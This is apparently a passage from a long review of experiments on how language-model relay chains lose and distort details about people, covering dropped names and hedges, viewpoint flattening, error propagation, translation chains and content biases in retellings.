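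Fitting the rate to the first 20 hops instead predicts too much loss by hop 100. To keep a third of its details after 20 hops, a chain has to lose about 5.3% of the remaining details at each hop, which would leave 0.1 details after 100 hops. The real chains still had 8.8. No single rate fits because some kinds of detail have a half-life of one hop, while others last through the whole experiment and change little after the fragile ones are gone.

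Losses also leveled off among Allport and Postman's volunteers. Allport and Postman attributed this to rote repetition, but that explanation doesn't fit a model that can read the text as it writes. The model's losses more likely level off because a 50-word message contains little that an agent would judge unimportant.

The early loss matters because a news item that goes through a summariser, a content site and a chatbot has made three hops, not 100. If a type of detail with half-life h disappears at a steady rate, the share left after t hops is 2^(−t/h). After three hops, about 13% of hedges and claims would be left, given their half-life of one hop, compared with 74% to 96% of personal names, whose half-life is between 7 and 57 hops. These are rough estimates, and they are too high if the loss within each type was also fastest at the start.

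After a few hops, a text probably still names the person but has lost most of the wording that limited its claims about them. After 100 hops, the name is often gone too. A short chain could therefore do a named person more harm than a long one.

The survival count records the hedge "likely to increase" as lost whether an agent writes that the budget will increase or drops the subject of the budget altogether. Only the first change makes the text more certain. Ghafouri and Ferrara infer that certainty grows, but the claims had the same one-hop half-life as the hedges, so agents may often have dropped both together. In their separate study of certainty, hedged texts did become more assertive, while very assertive ones became less so.

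Short chains also lost a lot in Liu's puzzle worlds, where the notes did not preserve between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its full history, depending on the model.

### Viewpoints without anyone who holds them

Tran's objection lost its attribution in an article that was mostly about a building project. For another study, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote a text made up almost entirely of conflicting views. It sets out three positions on how organisations should handle personal data and ends with the point that every approach has drawbacks. The text names nobody and introduces each position with a phrase such as "one perspective emphasizes" or "some observers suggest".

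After 100 hops, the average text kept 0.91 of the three views. A view counted as present if at least two of its keywords appeared, so the count may have missed some paraphrases. Words such as "framework" and "pillars" rose from 3.39 to 5.91 per hundred words, and instructional wording such as "prioritize" rose from 1.13 to 3.08. The average final text contained about one numbered or bulleted list, though the source had none. All the source texts acknowledged that the choice involved trade-offs, compared with 59% of the final texts.

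One final text lists "three primary trade-offs", such as "Utility vs. Security", and attributes no beliefs or arguments to anyone. The rewriting added only a little advocacy, which a judging model scored at 1.04 out of 5 for the source and 1.88 at the end.

The same judge rated from 1 to 5 how far each text presented a framework rather than people's viewpoints, and the average rose from 1.33 to 3.29. Few of the final texts scored near that average. The standard deviation at the end was 1.88, close to the largest possible for a mean of 3.29 on this scale. If the judge gave only whole numbers, at least 85% of the final texts scored either 1 or 5. Roughly half of the chains ended in a full framework, and most of the others scored as if they had not moved toward one. Those others may still have lost viewpoints, since few survived on average.

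The views in this study belonged to unnamed observers, so it can't show how often summaries stop attributing a view to a named person. But the change resembles what happened to Tran, where the summary kept the issue and dropped the person who raised it. In a story about misconduct, the same change would remove the accuser and keep the accusation as one of the "issues" around the accused.

### What readers noticed

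For each of their five studies, Ghafouri and Ferrara also ran an experiment with about 200 human readers, recruited through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. Participants read either original texts or versions that had been through 100 hops and the final step. The table gives their average answers, which are on a scale from 1 to 7 except for recall.

| Text | Measure | Original | Relayed |
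|---|---|---|---|
| Library article | facts recalled, out of 4 | 3.24 | 1.69 |
| Library article | has enough information | 3.49 | 2.86 |
| Hedged text on sweeteners | author is credible | 3.78 | 4.42 |
| Assertive text on sweeteners | author is credible | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Data and privacy | presents perspectives fairly | 5.90 | 4.85 |
| Controversial campus speaker | presents both sides fairly | 6.46 | 4.46 |
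| Calm post about a new job | feels genuine | 5.25 | 3.72 |
| Excited post about a new job | feels genuine | 6.02 | 4.74 |

Recall fell from 81% to 42% because the relayed library article no longer contained two of the four answers, not because people read it carelessly. Readers got the two remaining answers, the cost and the level of public support, right 78% and 88% of the time, about as well as readers of the original did across all four questions. Only 2% and 1% of readers correctly gave the missing answers, the number of jobs and the name of the councilman who objected.

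The 1% is far below chance. In the published questionnaire, the question of who thought the timeline unrealistic has three possible answers: Vasquez, Tran and Park. Unlike the question about jobs, it has no "not provided" option, so someone guessing blindly would pick Tran a third of the time. If the list is complete and everyone had to answer, nearly all of these readers credited Tran's objection to somebody else, most likely Vasquez, the only official their version named. This remains a guess, because Ghafouri and Ferrara report how many answers were correct but not which wrong ones people chose. If it is right, leaving out Tran's name led readers to attribute his opinion to another person.

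The finding that relayed text seems more credible comes from readers' ratings of the two texts on artificial sweeteners, where the relayed versions also scored higher on trust and persuasiveness. Readers of the library article did not rate its credibility. They noticed that they lacked information, and their support for the project didn't differ significantly between the versions.

The original texts about sweeteners were also exaggerated. The assertive one calls its claims "irrefutable fact", and the other describes sweeteners as "vague alternatives to sugar". Almost any plain rewrite would sound more credible than either. The relayed version of the assertive text is a single mild sentence, which readers had good reason to prefer. So the experiment shows that chains can make writing with a poorly chosen tone sound more trustworthy. It is still unknown whether they do the same for a competent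 news report about a real person.

The losses in perceived fairness were large. Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers, was 0.92 for the data text and 1.78 for the text on the campus speaker. Values above 0.8 usually count as large. Readers of the data text also felt they understood the issue less well (3.39, down from 4.71).

The two posts are the only first-person accounts of somebody's own life in these reader experiments, and their writer is also invented. The relayed versions refer to the writer as "a user" or "the user", and the one based on the calm post adds a search for housing near a light rail line that the writer never mentioned. Readers found both versions clearly less genuine than the originals (d = 0.97 and 0.87). The chains had muted the excited post's emotion, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the calm post had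 little emotion to lose.

Each of these comparisons uses one relayed text out of 100 chains. Responses from two hundred readers can show reliably that people react differently to that text, but the comparison doesn't test how people would react to the other 99.

### How far the figures reach

The large number of chains makes the averages for the library article precise, but they describe only that article. The 100% survival rate for place names comes from a single word, "Riverside", which is also what the story is about, and the range for personal names comes from three people with different roles in the story. Summaries of an article about Tran himself would probably keep his name far longer. News about misconduct usually names its subject in the headline, so a name loss of more than half may be too high an estimate for the accused and about right for witnesses.

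The invented names are not entirely neutral. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) asked language models to make up experts, and "Elena Vasquez" appeared in as many as 66% of one Claude model's answers. The name is now on many AI-written web pages. The Gemini model in that study produced "Aris Thorne" more often, but a later Gemini model may well have been trained on text containing Vasquez's name. That exposure could give her name an advantage over Tran's and Park's, separate from any effect of her role as the person who signs. Swapping the names between the officials would separate the two explanations. None of this shows how a model treats a real politician's name.

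Other models may also cut more. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) includes a small test in which three models briefly described the same 100 news articles. Gemini-3 used 145.7 words on average and GPT-4.1 used 86.6, so a chain of GPT-4.1 agents might omit a councilman sooner.

The instruction probably matters as much. An agent told to share the important parts may leave things out. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, the agents had to re-encode a message faithfully, and at least 97.3% of the tested facts were still recoverable after six hops.

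## How much of the loss is due to the instructions and the model?

Chains of models don't always shorten a text. In *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a line of 15 agents pass along ten short stories, with ten runs for each story, and the resulting versions were usually longer than the originals. The stories were fictional, and most of the characters in the published samples have no names.

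The two models in the experiment differed widely in accuracy. Human judges found that the information had changed in 45.5% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 9.5% with GPT-4. When an embedding similarity below 0.74 counted as a change, the figures were 76% and 0%, so this measure missed every change that the judges found in GPT-4's versions.

The measure of shortening was −97% for GPT-3.5 and −92% for GPT-4. Liu and colleagues define such rates as the share of cases that show an effect, so the figures probably mean that almost every version was longer than its source, not that the texts nearly doubled in length. They contrast this with human rumours, which they say get shorter. But the old man's story has only 53 words, about as many as the library article had left after 100 hops, so the models had little to cut. The instructions also differed. Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for the important parts, while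 Liu and colleagues asked each agent to pass the message on "in your own words as accurately as possible".

### Four words in the prompt

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models, objects to the phrase "as accurately as possible" in that instruction. It argues that when an agent is told to be accurate, its accuracy shows how well it follows instructions and reveals little about how models naturally pass information on. The auditors reran the chain with 20 of the original texts, 15 agents and GPT-3.5. One set of 100 chains kept the full instruction, a second set dropped "as accurately as possible", and a third asked for the message "as inaccurately as possible".

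Without the four words, similarity to the source fell by about 0.011 more per hop (p < 0.0001), or roughly 0.16 more over 15 hops, on a scale where 1 means identical. The auditors found no significant difference between the chains with no accuracy instruction and those told to be inaccurate (p = 0.079), and they concluded that the earlier accuracy came from the prompt.

The first result is more convincing than the second. A p-value of 0.079 doesn't show that two conditions are the same. The estimated difference was 0.044, with a standard error about ten times as large as in the first comparison, so the second comparison could easily have missed a real difference. The auditors checked whether rewording the prompts changed the results of two other experiments, but they didn't check this one. Because they measured only similarity, their figures don't show which details disappeared or whether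 the stories still grew.

Whether the instruction to be accurate is a flaw depends on the purpose of the experiment. Allport and Postman also told their volunteers to be accurate, so an experiment meant for comparison with theirs should include that instruction. An engineer who wants a news summary to stay correct can use it as an easy partial remedy.

### Twelve facts, five formats

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the instruction "as accurately as possible" lets the agent decide what accuracy requires. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, the independent researcher Sicheng Zeng tested a more exact instruction and compared a strong model with a weak one. Each source text was a short work brief that a program wrote from twelve facts. For example, a software brief named the ticket owner, the reviewer and the on-call contact, and included facts such as a deadline, a budget and a ban on a certain kind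 of change to the database. All the people were invented.

Every agent had to reissue the complete brief, in one of five formats:

- free prose
- prose with a precision instruction, to convey every fact and keep names, numbers and codes word for word
- JSON, a common data format, here with six fixed headings such as "people" and "quantities"
- triples, which are lines of the form "ticket | owner | Felix Okafor"
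- key-value lines, such as "ticket_owner: Felix Okafor"

After each hop, a grading model read only the latest message and answered twelve questions about it. A program then compared the answers with the original facts. Both models had the same grader, so a weaker agent couldn't score lower because its grader was also weaker.

The strong model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, carried 100 briefs through six hops in each format and kept between 97.3% and 100% of the facts. The weak model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, is small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. On 50 briefs, it kept 82% of the facts with the precision instruction and 61% when the facts were written as triples, with the other formats in between.

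Zeng also had the strong model identify the most urgent item before each rewrite, since agents in real systems rarely just copy. The messages became 24% to 53% longer, but the share of facts that survived changed by less than two percentage points.

### Loss at the first hop and loss on the way

The first agent has a harder task than the others because it must convert a prose brief into the required format. Later agents only have to reproduce a message already in that format. Zeng therefore separates the loss at the first hop from the drift over the next five.

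With the strong model, nearly all the loss came at the first hop. Its key-value messages were missing about 2.7% of the facts from the start, and that share then stayed level. Only free-prose messages kept losing facts, by 0.4 points in total.

The weak model lost facts at both stages. The table shows the share of facts that its messages still contained word for word, which can be measured without a grader.

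| Format | After hop 1 | After hop 6 | Points lost in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with precision instruction | 94.7% | 81.5% | 13.2 |
| Free prose | 87.3% | 70.7% | 16.6 |
| JSON | 84.2% | 80.0% | 4.2 |
| Triples | 83.0% | 64.5% | 18.5 |
| Key-value lines | 72.5% | 59.3% | 13.2 |

JSON lost many facts at the first hop but few after it. Fixed headings such as "people" may help because the next agent has to fill them in. Key-value lines are also rigid but lost three times as much as JSON after the first hop, so structure alone can't explain JSON's advantage. The model has also probably seen far more JSON than key-value lines in training, and Zeng could not separate the effect of this from that of the headings.

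The precision instruction avoids most of the loss at the first hop because the text stays in prose. It also names the kinds of words that must not change, which leaves the agent less to decide. With the strong model, it preserved every fact in messages 26% shorter than the JSON ones. The weak model still drifted with this instruction. If the rates for the first six hops continued, JSON would do better than the instruction from about the ninth or tenth hop, but nobody has run the chain that far.

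The instruction protects names, numbers and codes, but not hedges such as "allegedly". An agent following it on a news story might therefore keep a deputy treasurer's name and the exact sum but drop the hedge. Zeng's briefs contained no accusations or denials, so this wasn't tested. Adding hedges and attributions to the list of protected words would be easy to test.

### The name-swap test

Zeng also deliberately introduced an error into the weak model's chains. After the third hop, a program replaced the owner's name everywhere in the message with a plausible name that the brief didn't contain. For example, Felix Okafor became Hassan Petrov. The chain then split into two branches, one with the wrong name and one with the right name, so any later difference between them came from the swap or from chance.

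The test was possible in 164 of 200 chains. In the other 36, the owner's name had already gone by the third hop.

Three hops later, the wrong name remained in 83% of the key-value chains, 97% of the JSON chains and all of the chains with the precision instruction. In the undisturbed branches, the right name survived in 86% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. The weak model copied a false name about as reliably as a true one, and the formats that best preserved facts also preserved the error well.

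When the grader had to name the owner from the final message, it gave the wrong name, Hassan Petrov, in 76% to 86% of chains. A larger share of final messages contained that name, so some probably still mentioned Petrov but no longer clearly as the owner. The swap caused no detectable loss among the other eleven facts, although the data for free prose can't rule out a loss of up to 13 points.

An agent could have restored the name "Felix Okafor" only by guessing. The program had changed every mention, so the message didn't contradict itself, and none of the other facts identified the owner. Both men were invented, so the model couldn't have learned about either of them in training. The same would be true if someone replaced the name of Mira Tolvane, the invented deputy treasurer, throughout the text.

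An agent might have noticed the error if only one of two mentions had changed, or if the brief had included the owner's email address, but Zeng did not test errors that leave such clues. If a name is famous, a model could also draw on what it learned in training, which might help it restore the right person or lead it to replace an obscure official with a better-known one.

*The Decomposition Tax* (2026) cites an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which an inspector agent reviewed other agents' messages and recovered up to 96.4% of the planted errors. But an inspector that received only the swapped brief would have no more information than the agents that passed it on. To catch the error, it would need the original brief or another record of who owned the ticket.

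### Translation chains

Earlier experiments had made loss look unavoidable. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) translated texts from English into another language and back 100 times. They used 150 short texts each from 2024 BBC news articles, book summaries and film scripts. The news articles make this one of the few chain experiments that include claims about real people, although the researchers didn't score those claims separately.

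One of the articles begins with a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, repeatedly translated the article into Thai and back. By the tenth round, the driver had disappeared from the story and a bus had been fined $50,000. By the fiftieth, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation. By the hundredth, the money had gone to a small car, and the story no longer mentioned any wrongdoing.

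The choice of language made a large difference. On the news articles, facts disappeared about five times as fast through Thai as through French with both Llama and Mistral, which are similar in size. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that models do worse in languages that were rare in their training data. The alphabet can't be the whole reason, because Mistral lost facts faster through Vietnamese, which uses the Latin alphabet, than through Chinese in all three collections.

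A chain through French and Thai had about 6% of its facts left after ten rounds, and one that also went through Chinese and German had about 5%. The second chain took five translations per round instead of three, so its text had been translated 50 times rather than 30. The comparison therefore doesn't show that adding languages does any harm beyond the extra translations.

They also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Near zero, Llama's translations through French lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then hardly changed, much like the strong model's messages in Zeng's relay. At the highest setting, the loss continued throughout. In one low-temperature example, the text after 100 rounds still included the claim that UEFA, the European football body, had fined the English and Irish associations because their anthems were booed. At a temperature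 of 0.75, the final text described the anthems as "deemed offensive", which shifts the blame from the crowd to the anthems.

Stricter prompts also helped. Llama kept the fewest facts when told only to translate, more when told to preserve all the original meaning, and the most when told not to "add, omit, or modify any details". This agrees with the results from the rumour chain and the relay. But the test used one small model and 30 articles, and the stricter prompts reduced the loss without stopping it. In a separate test, models of this size lost facts steadily over 100 rounds of rephrasing, even though every prompt included an instruction to preserve the full meaning.

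### When the task changes the text

According to Zeng, the strong relay differed from the earlier collapses because its agents only had to reissue the text, while agents in the other chains had to transform it. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) test this well in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, because they required a real transformation that should have lost nothing.

Researchers gave 19 models pairs of opposite editing tasks. In one pair, the model had to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge the files back into one ledger in order of date. A perfect editor would end up with the original document. Each chain had ten such pairs, or 20 hops, and the researchers scored how much of the document was still correct. They used real documents from 52 fields, including genealogy, but didn't score statements about people separately.

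The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept 81% of the content, and the average across all 19 models was about half. So strong models can lose a good deal even when the task requires them to preserve everything. The kind of text matters a lot, since most of the models handled Python code almost without loss. Length matters too. GPT-5.4 kept 91% of the content of documents about 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and 60% when they were ten times longer. Zeng's relay messages averaged fewer than 200 tokens in some formats, which must have made them easier to copy.

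Laban and colleagues also found that weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly altered it. A better model may therefore leave fewer gaps in an account of someone's conduct, but a larger share of its errors will be false statements. About 80% of the damage came from occasional rounds in which a document lost at least ten points, so a chain could do little damage for several rounds and then a lot in one.

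### What the comparisons can separate

The effect of format is the clearest, because Zeng changed the format while keeping the model and the briefs the same. After six hops, the gap between the best and worst formats was about two points with the strong model and 20 points with the weak one. Engineers who use a strong model throughout can mostly choose the format for convenience, but the choice becomes important if even one model in the chain is weak.

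The model's capability matters more than the instructions. In the relay, the weak model did 18 to 37 points worse than the strong one, depending on the format. The two models came from different companies and differed in size, and the weak one also ran in a compressed form, so the experiment doesn't show which difference was responsible. Laban and colleagues give broader evidence, because they had 19 models do the same edits. GPT-4o kept 15% of the content, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, kept 72%. Models released since then may do better still.

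The task probably has a large effect, but this effect is the hardest to isolate. The obvious comparison is between the relay and the library article, which differ in almost every way.

| Experiment | What agents had to do | Model | Hops | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghafouri and Ferrara | share the important parts | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 100 | 34% of details |
| *Faithful, Not Corrective* | reissue everything | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 | 97% to 100% of facts |
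| *Faithful, Not Corrective* | reissue everything | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 6 | 61% to 82% of facts |
| Laban and colleagues | edit, then undo the edit | Gemini 3 Flash | 20 | 36% of content |
| Laban and colleagues | edit, then undo the edit | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 81% of content |

The number of hops can't explain the gap, since most of the library article's loss happened early in the chain. The instruction is the most likely cause, because only the relay agents were told to keep everything.

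The model may also have contributed to the loss. Gemini 3 Flash finished fifteenth out of 19 in the editing test, far behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a stronger model might have kept more of the library article under the same instruction. The sources also differed, since someone needs every line of a work brief, but a summariser could reasonably cut the quotations and background in a news article.

Ghafouri and Ferrara list testing other models and changed instructions as future work. Zeng varied only the instruction with a strong model, but did so on work briefs, where free prose already kept nearly every fact. The experiments that varied the instruction on stories and news articles used GPT-3.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, both far weaker than current models. It is still unknown how much of a news story about a named person a strong model would keep if its prompt told it to leave nothing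 out.

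## Do models favour the same details about people as humans do?

A content bias is a tendency to pass on some kinds of information more than others. In a review of the human research, Stubbersfield (2022) lists biases towards content that stirs emotion, concerns threats, describes social interaction, fits a stereotype or slightly contradicts ordinary expectations. Any of these could change what readers learn about a real person. A bias towards negative events, for example, would make an accusation more likely to be passed on than thirty years of good work described in the same article.

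An early version of ChatGPT showed much the same biases as people when two researchers gave it the stories people had been given. That model is nearly four years old. In a more recent experiment, a newer model made texts calmer and less negative when it rewrote them. The people in all these chains were invented or unnamed.

### Old stories, new participant

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, tested ChatGPT-3 with the materials from five earlier experiments on human chains. They used the version that was online on 9 January 2023. The instruction began "Please summarize this story making sure to make it shorter" and allowed the model to omit information. In most experiments, they ran five chains of three hops each. They preregistered their predictions, and for four of the five experiments an independent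 coder who didn't know the predictions repeated the coding.

They measure a bias as β, the difference between two survival rates. If the retellings kept 30% of the negative details and 18% of the positive ones, β would be 0.12.

The three experiments that matter most for claims about people each used a single story, so each result comes from 15 short texts. Judging by the p-values, the differences are unlikely to be chance variation between ChatGPT's runs on that story, but another story might give a different result. ChatGPT also changed the text little after the first step of each chain, so three versions from one chain are hardly better evidence than one.

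### Gender stereotypes

The human experiment, published by the psychologist Yoshihisa Kashima in 2000, used a story about a married couple. The husband invites his boss to dinner in the hope of a promotion, and his wife cooks, which fits a gender stereotype. Before the dinner she goes out for drinks with friends, which doesn't fit it. In the early retellings, people kept more of the details that didn't fit the stereotype, but over the whole chain they kept more of those that did. Later research suggested that the bias came from what tellers were trying to communicate, not from their memory.

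ChatGPT also favoured the stereotypical details, by about six percentage points (β = 0.058, p < 0.01). This was the smallest effect, but it appeared from the first hop. If a woman did something unexpected, a person may therefore be more likely to keep that detail in a first retelling than a model is in a first summary.

Some newer evidence concerns real people, though it comes from single summaries. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) studied 154 interviews in which real but anonymous Americans describe the chapters of their lives. The researchers measured how summaries differed between groups, and whether a model found different themes in an interview when the prompt gave the speaker's race and gender. They found both race and gender bias, including stereotypes against men who express emotion.

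### Bad news and doubtful events

In *The sky is falling*, Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues (2017) gave people a story about a girl's flight to Australia that mixed good, bad and ambiguous events. She is moved to business class but sits near a man "with a nasty cold". She also sees a man take an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft. People passed on more of the bad events than the good ones, and they tended to resolve the ambiguous events negatively.

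ChatGPT kept negative details more often than positive ones, by about 12 points (β = 0.117), and resolved most of the ambiguous details negatively (β = 0.183; p < 0.001 for both). The second result should worry anyone named in a text more than the first, because a summary that turns the man with the bag into a thief adds an accusation that wasn't in the source, while one that drops praise and keeps a real accusation is unbalanced.

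Subbiah and colleagues report similar errors in two of the life-story summaries. One Black interviewee described growing up with few positive encounters with white people, which a model summarised as "hatred for white people". Another man described early success at school and a later addiction connected to his family. In the summary, his entire life had revolved around addiction.

But one of their published examples shows the opposite error. A woman recalled that training for her first office job overwhelmed her so much that she didn't take the job, and that both her brothers had severe health problems. Llama-8B, a small open model, left all of this out of its summary, wrote that she "excelled", and listed gratitude and resilience among her themes. These cases don't show which kind of error is more common, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

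### Is it gossip, or any news about people?

The human evidence on gossip comes from Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar (2006), *A bias for social information in human cultural transmission*. They ran two experiments, each with ten chains of four people, using short texts about a student called Nancy. In the first experiment, one text was gossip that Nancy was having an affair with her married professor and had become pregnant. The other two gave plain facts about Nancy's studies and about the city of Denver. People passed on the gossip more fully and accurately than either of the other texts.

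That comparison was unfair because the plain facts had no plot. For the second experiment, Mesoudi and colleagues rewrote them as sequences of events and added an everyday social story, in which Nancy gets lost on her way to a swimming pool and an old man asks a bus driver for directions. People passed on this story as well as the one about the affair, and both better than the texts without social interaction. So the original study found that people passed on gossip better than non-social information, but no better than other social information.

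The tie is less secure than it sounds. When the same data are analysed with multilevel regression, gossip comes out ahead in correctly recalled details, though not in the total amount recalled. *Fictional Stories Reveal Human Biases* (2011), a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, partly repeated the experiment and found that people recalled the gossip far more accurately than the swimming pool story. It found no clear difference between social and non-social stories, which casts some doubt on the wider social bias too. The thesis also notes that Nancy gets what she wants in both social stories but oversleeps and misses her lecture in the non-social one, a difference that might affect recall. However, a version of the non-social story in which she succeeded was not recalled significantly better.

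ChatGPT kept far more social than non-social information (β = 0.321, p < 0.001). Unlike the people in the original experiment, it also kept significantly more gossip than everyday social information, and this explained most of the advantage of social over non-social information. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that the model may have a stronger bias towards emotional social information, perhaps especially when it is negative.

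The difference in materials may also explain the result. The human experiment used four separate texts, while Acerbi and Stubbersfield combined them into one story and asked ChatGPT to shorten it. Almost any editor shortening a story about an affair, a pregnancy and a trip to the pool would cut the trip to the pool. Ghafouri and Ferrara found a clear effect of this kind of competition in a study of political arguments. On its own, the argument that a controversial speaker would damage a university's reputation kept 38% of its content after 100 hops. When it shared a text with three other arguments, it kept 15%, while the free speech argument rose from 18% to 27%. ChatGPT's preference for gossip may partly reflect which events mattered most to the combined story, and people might have made the same cuts.

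News articles usually mix material in this way. One article may cover both an official's affair and her work on a drainage committee, so the result for the combined story is probably more relevant, whatever its cause.

### Threats and strange events

The largest effect was found in statements about products rather than people. ChatGPT kept threats, such as a warning that an invented running shoe could sprain the wearer's ankles, far more often than other statements (β = 0.523). It kept negative statements that were not threatening only slightly more often than neutral ones (β = 0.070). Human participants had shown the same pattern. Nobody has tested whether a claim that a person is dangerous gets a similar advantage, but if it does, allegations of violence would be among the last details to disappear.

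The fifth experiment used two stories modelled on creation myths. As people had done, ChatGPT favoured negative events, social events and biologically impossible ones, such as hairs turning into spiders, over other kinds of event (β = 0.076 for the three kinds together).

### Do newer models have the same biases?

Acerbi and Stubbersfield expected the biases to persist in later models. They argued that developers work to remove gender stereotypes but have little reason to treat a preference for gossip or bad news as harmful. That was a reasonable guess in 2023, but nobody seems to have rerun the five experiments on a newer model, so the results are best treated as a record of how one early system behaved.

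Indirect evidence somewhat supports the guess. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reviews studies of bias in models and concludes that many biases have grown with each new generation of models and are typically stronger in models than in the people who wrote the training data. Its examples include choosing between job candidates, which is a different task from retelling a story.

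The review also challenges part of Acerbi and Stubbersfield's explanation for the 2023 results. They argue that people have content biases because attending to threats and to other people's relationships helped their ancestors, while a model can only pick up a bias from its training text, which biased humans wrote and selected. But the review cites experiments in which models developed preferences between made-up social groups that could not have appeared in any training text. Models may therefore have some biases about people that they did not copy from humans.

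*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that language models sometimes change the framing of product reviews when summarising them. GPT-3.5 and two Llama models did so for about 15% of reviews, and Phi-3-mini did so for 34.5%. For all four, the most common change was from positive to neutral. The models may have dropped praise in particular or toned down praise and criticism alike, so this result alone doesn't show that they favour negative details.

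### What happens to emotion in a long chain

Ghafouri and Ferrara tested directly whether models tone text down, using the same 100-hop chains of Gemini 3.0 Flash as for the library article. They wrote five versions of a social media post announcing a new job, with the same facts but tones ranging from flat statements to capital letters and crying. A judging model rated the emotional intensity of each text from 1 to 7. The average fell from about 4.2 to 2.2, mostly in the first ten hops. When one text contained all five posts, the gap between its most and least emotional parts shrank from 4.54 points to 1.29.

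They conclude that chains suppress strong emotion selectively, because the two most intense posts each lost more than three points and the others lost less than 1.5. This depends on how the loss is counted. The calmest post fell from 2.30 to 1.06, almost the largest drop possible on a scale that stops at 1. The most excited post fell from 6.75 to 3.65 and was still the most emotional of the five. The second most excited post fell further, from 5.05 to 1.50, and went from clearly positive to slightly negative. It contained both "thrilled" and "terrified", and the chains may have kept more of the fear than the joy. There was only one post at each level of intensity, so its wording could be responsible.

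A related experiment kept the new job and a move to Seattle but varied the kind of emotion. The judging model had to choose which of five emotions best described each text. The table shows how often it chose the original emotion after 100 hops and after one more step, in which a model rewrote the text for a human reader.

| Emotion in the source | After 100 hops | After rewriting for a human |
|---|---|---|
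| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Ghafouri and Ferrara say that the muting was strongest for "morally charged negative emotions". Their figures support this for only one post, which expressed disgust. The angry post was also a moral complaint, about betrayal and being forced out of a job, but anger was still dominant in 94% of the chains. The angry texts did become milder, moving from 1.28 to 2.24 on a scale where 1 is very negative and 4 is neutral.

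The judge had no option for "no particular emotion", which makes some of the changes look larger than they were. After 100 hops, it labelled 61% of the texts that had originally expressed disgust as hopeful. A bland sentence about starting a job in Seattle would probably get that label too, because none of the other four fits it better. The same texts were close to neutral on the scale from negative to positive, so many of them may simply have lost their emotional tone.

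Anxiety changed most at the last step, when the texts were rewritten for a human. A hundred rewritings for other agents had left it almost unchanged, but this single rewriting turned most of the texts from mainly anxious to hopeful or some other tone. The library article hardly changed at this step. If a former employee's angry account of her manager went through such a chain, the public might read a story about a fresh start, which would misrepresent her and spare the manager.

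### People and ChatGPT under the same instructions

*Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues, 2024) compared people and a model more directly. In an earlier experiment, online workers had written 116 short stories that ranged from happy to sad. They had to avoid words such as "happy" and "sad", so the emotion came from the events. Another 348 people had then retold the stories in chains of three. Breithaupt and colleagues gave ChatGPT-3 the same stories and instructions, and more than a thousand people rated both sets of retellings.

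Every chain made its story much shorter, but the ratings of happiness and sadness barely changed in either set. This was true of both the sad stories and the mildly happy ones.

In other respects the human and ChatGPT retellings differed a great deal. At every step, 55% to 60% of the concepts in a human version were new. ChatGPT made most of its changes in the first retelling and then mostly repeated itself. One story is about a lonely old man whose neighbours use work as an excuse to avoid his talk about politics. By the third human retelling, he and his wife fight over politics and she prefers to be with her grandson, neither of which is in the source. All three of ChatGPT's versions stay close to the original, but they present work as the real reason the neighbours decline to talk.

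People also used negations about twice as often as ChatGPT (1.01% of words against 0.47%). This could matter to someone who denies an accusation. But the count doesn't show that ChatGPT reversed any statements, because a model can write "declined" for "did not want to" without changing the meaning.

Although the people and the models were given matching instructions, only the people had to work from memory, so they probably invented some of the extra details to fill gaps in what they remembered.

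### Why the results seem to conflict

ChatGPT favoured negative details in one study and left the emotional tone unchanged in another, while Gemini made negative posts milder. Differences between models can't explain all of this, because the first two studies both used ChatGPT-3. Breithaupt and colleagues attribute the conflict between those two to how the results were measured. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted only how much of the original information remained, whereas readers in the other study rated the whole text, including anything new. The stories also differed. The one about a flight to Australia mixed good and bad events, so the model could favour the bad ones, but a story that is happy throughout has few bad events to favour.

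Gemini may still favour different details from ChatGPT-3. Nobody has tested Gemini on the story of the flight or ChatGPT-3 on the posts about the new job, so it is unknown how much the choice of model matters.

Safety training is a plausible cause of the milder tone. Developers train models to be helpful and harmless, and Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that a model writing for a person treats "helpful" as "positive". The sudden rise of hope in the last step fits this idea but doesn't prove it, because they didn't compare the same model before and after such training. A lack of this training can't explain the negativity of ChatGPT-3 either, since OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with human feedback from its launch.

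The evidence for the effect of instructions is better. In the last step of the emotion study, only the instruction changed, while the model and the text stayed the same, and the share of texts that were mainly anxious fell by 69 percentage points. The instructions also differed between the other studies. Acerbi and Stubbersfield asked for a shorter story, Breithaupt and colleagues asked for a retelling in the model's own words, and Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for the important parts. An agent asked for the important parts of an excited post about a new job could reasonably keep the job and drop the excitement. But under that same instruction, anger and anxiety stayed mostly recognisable while disgust was lost, so the instruction alone doesn't explain which emotions survived.

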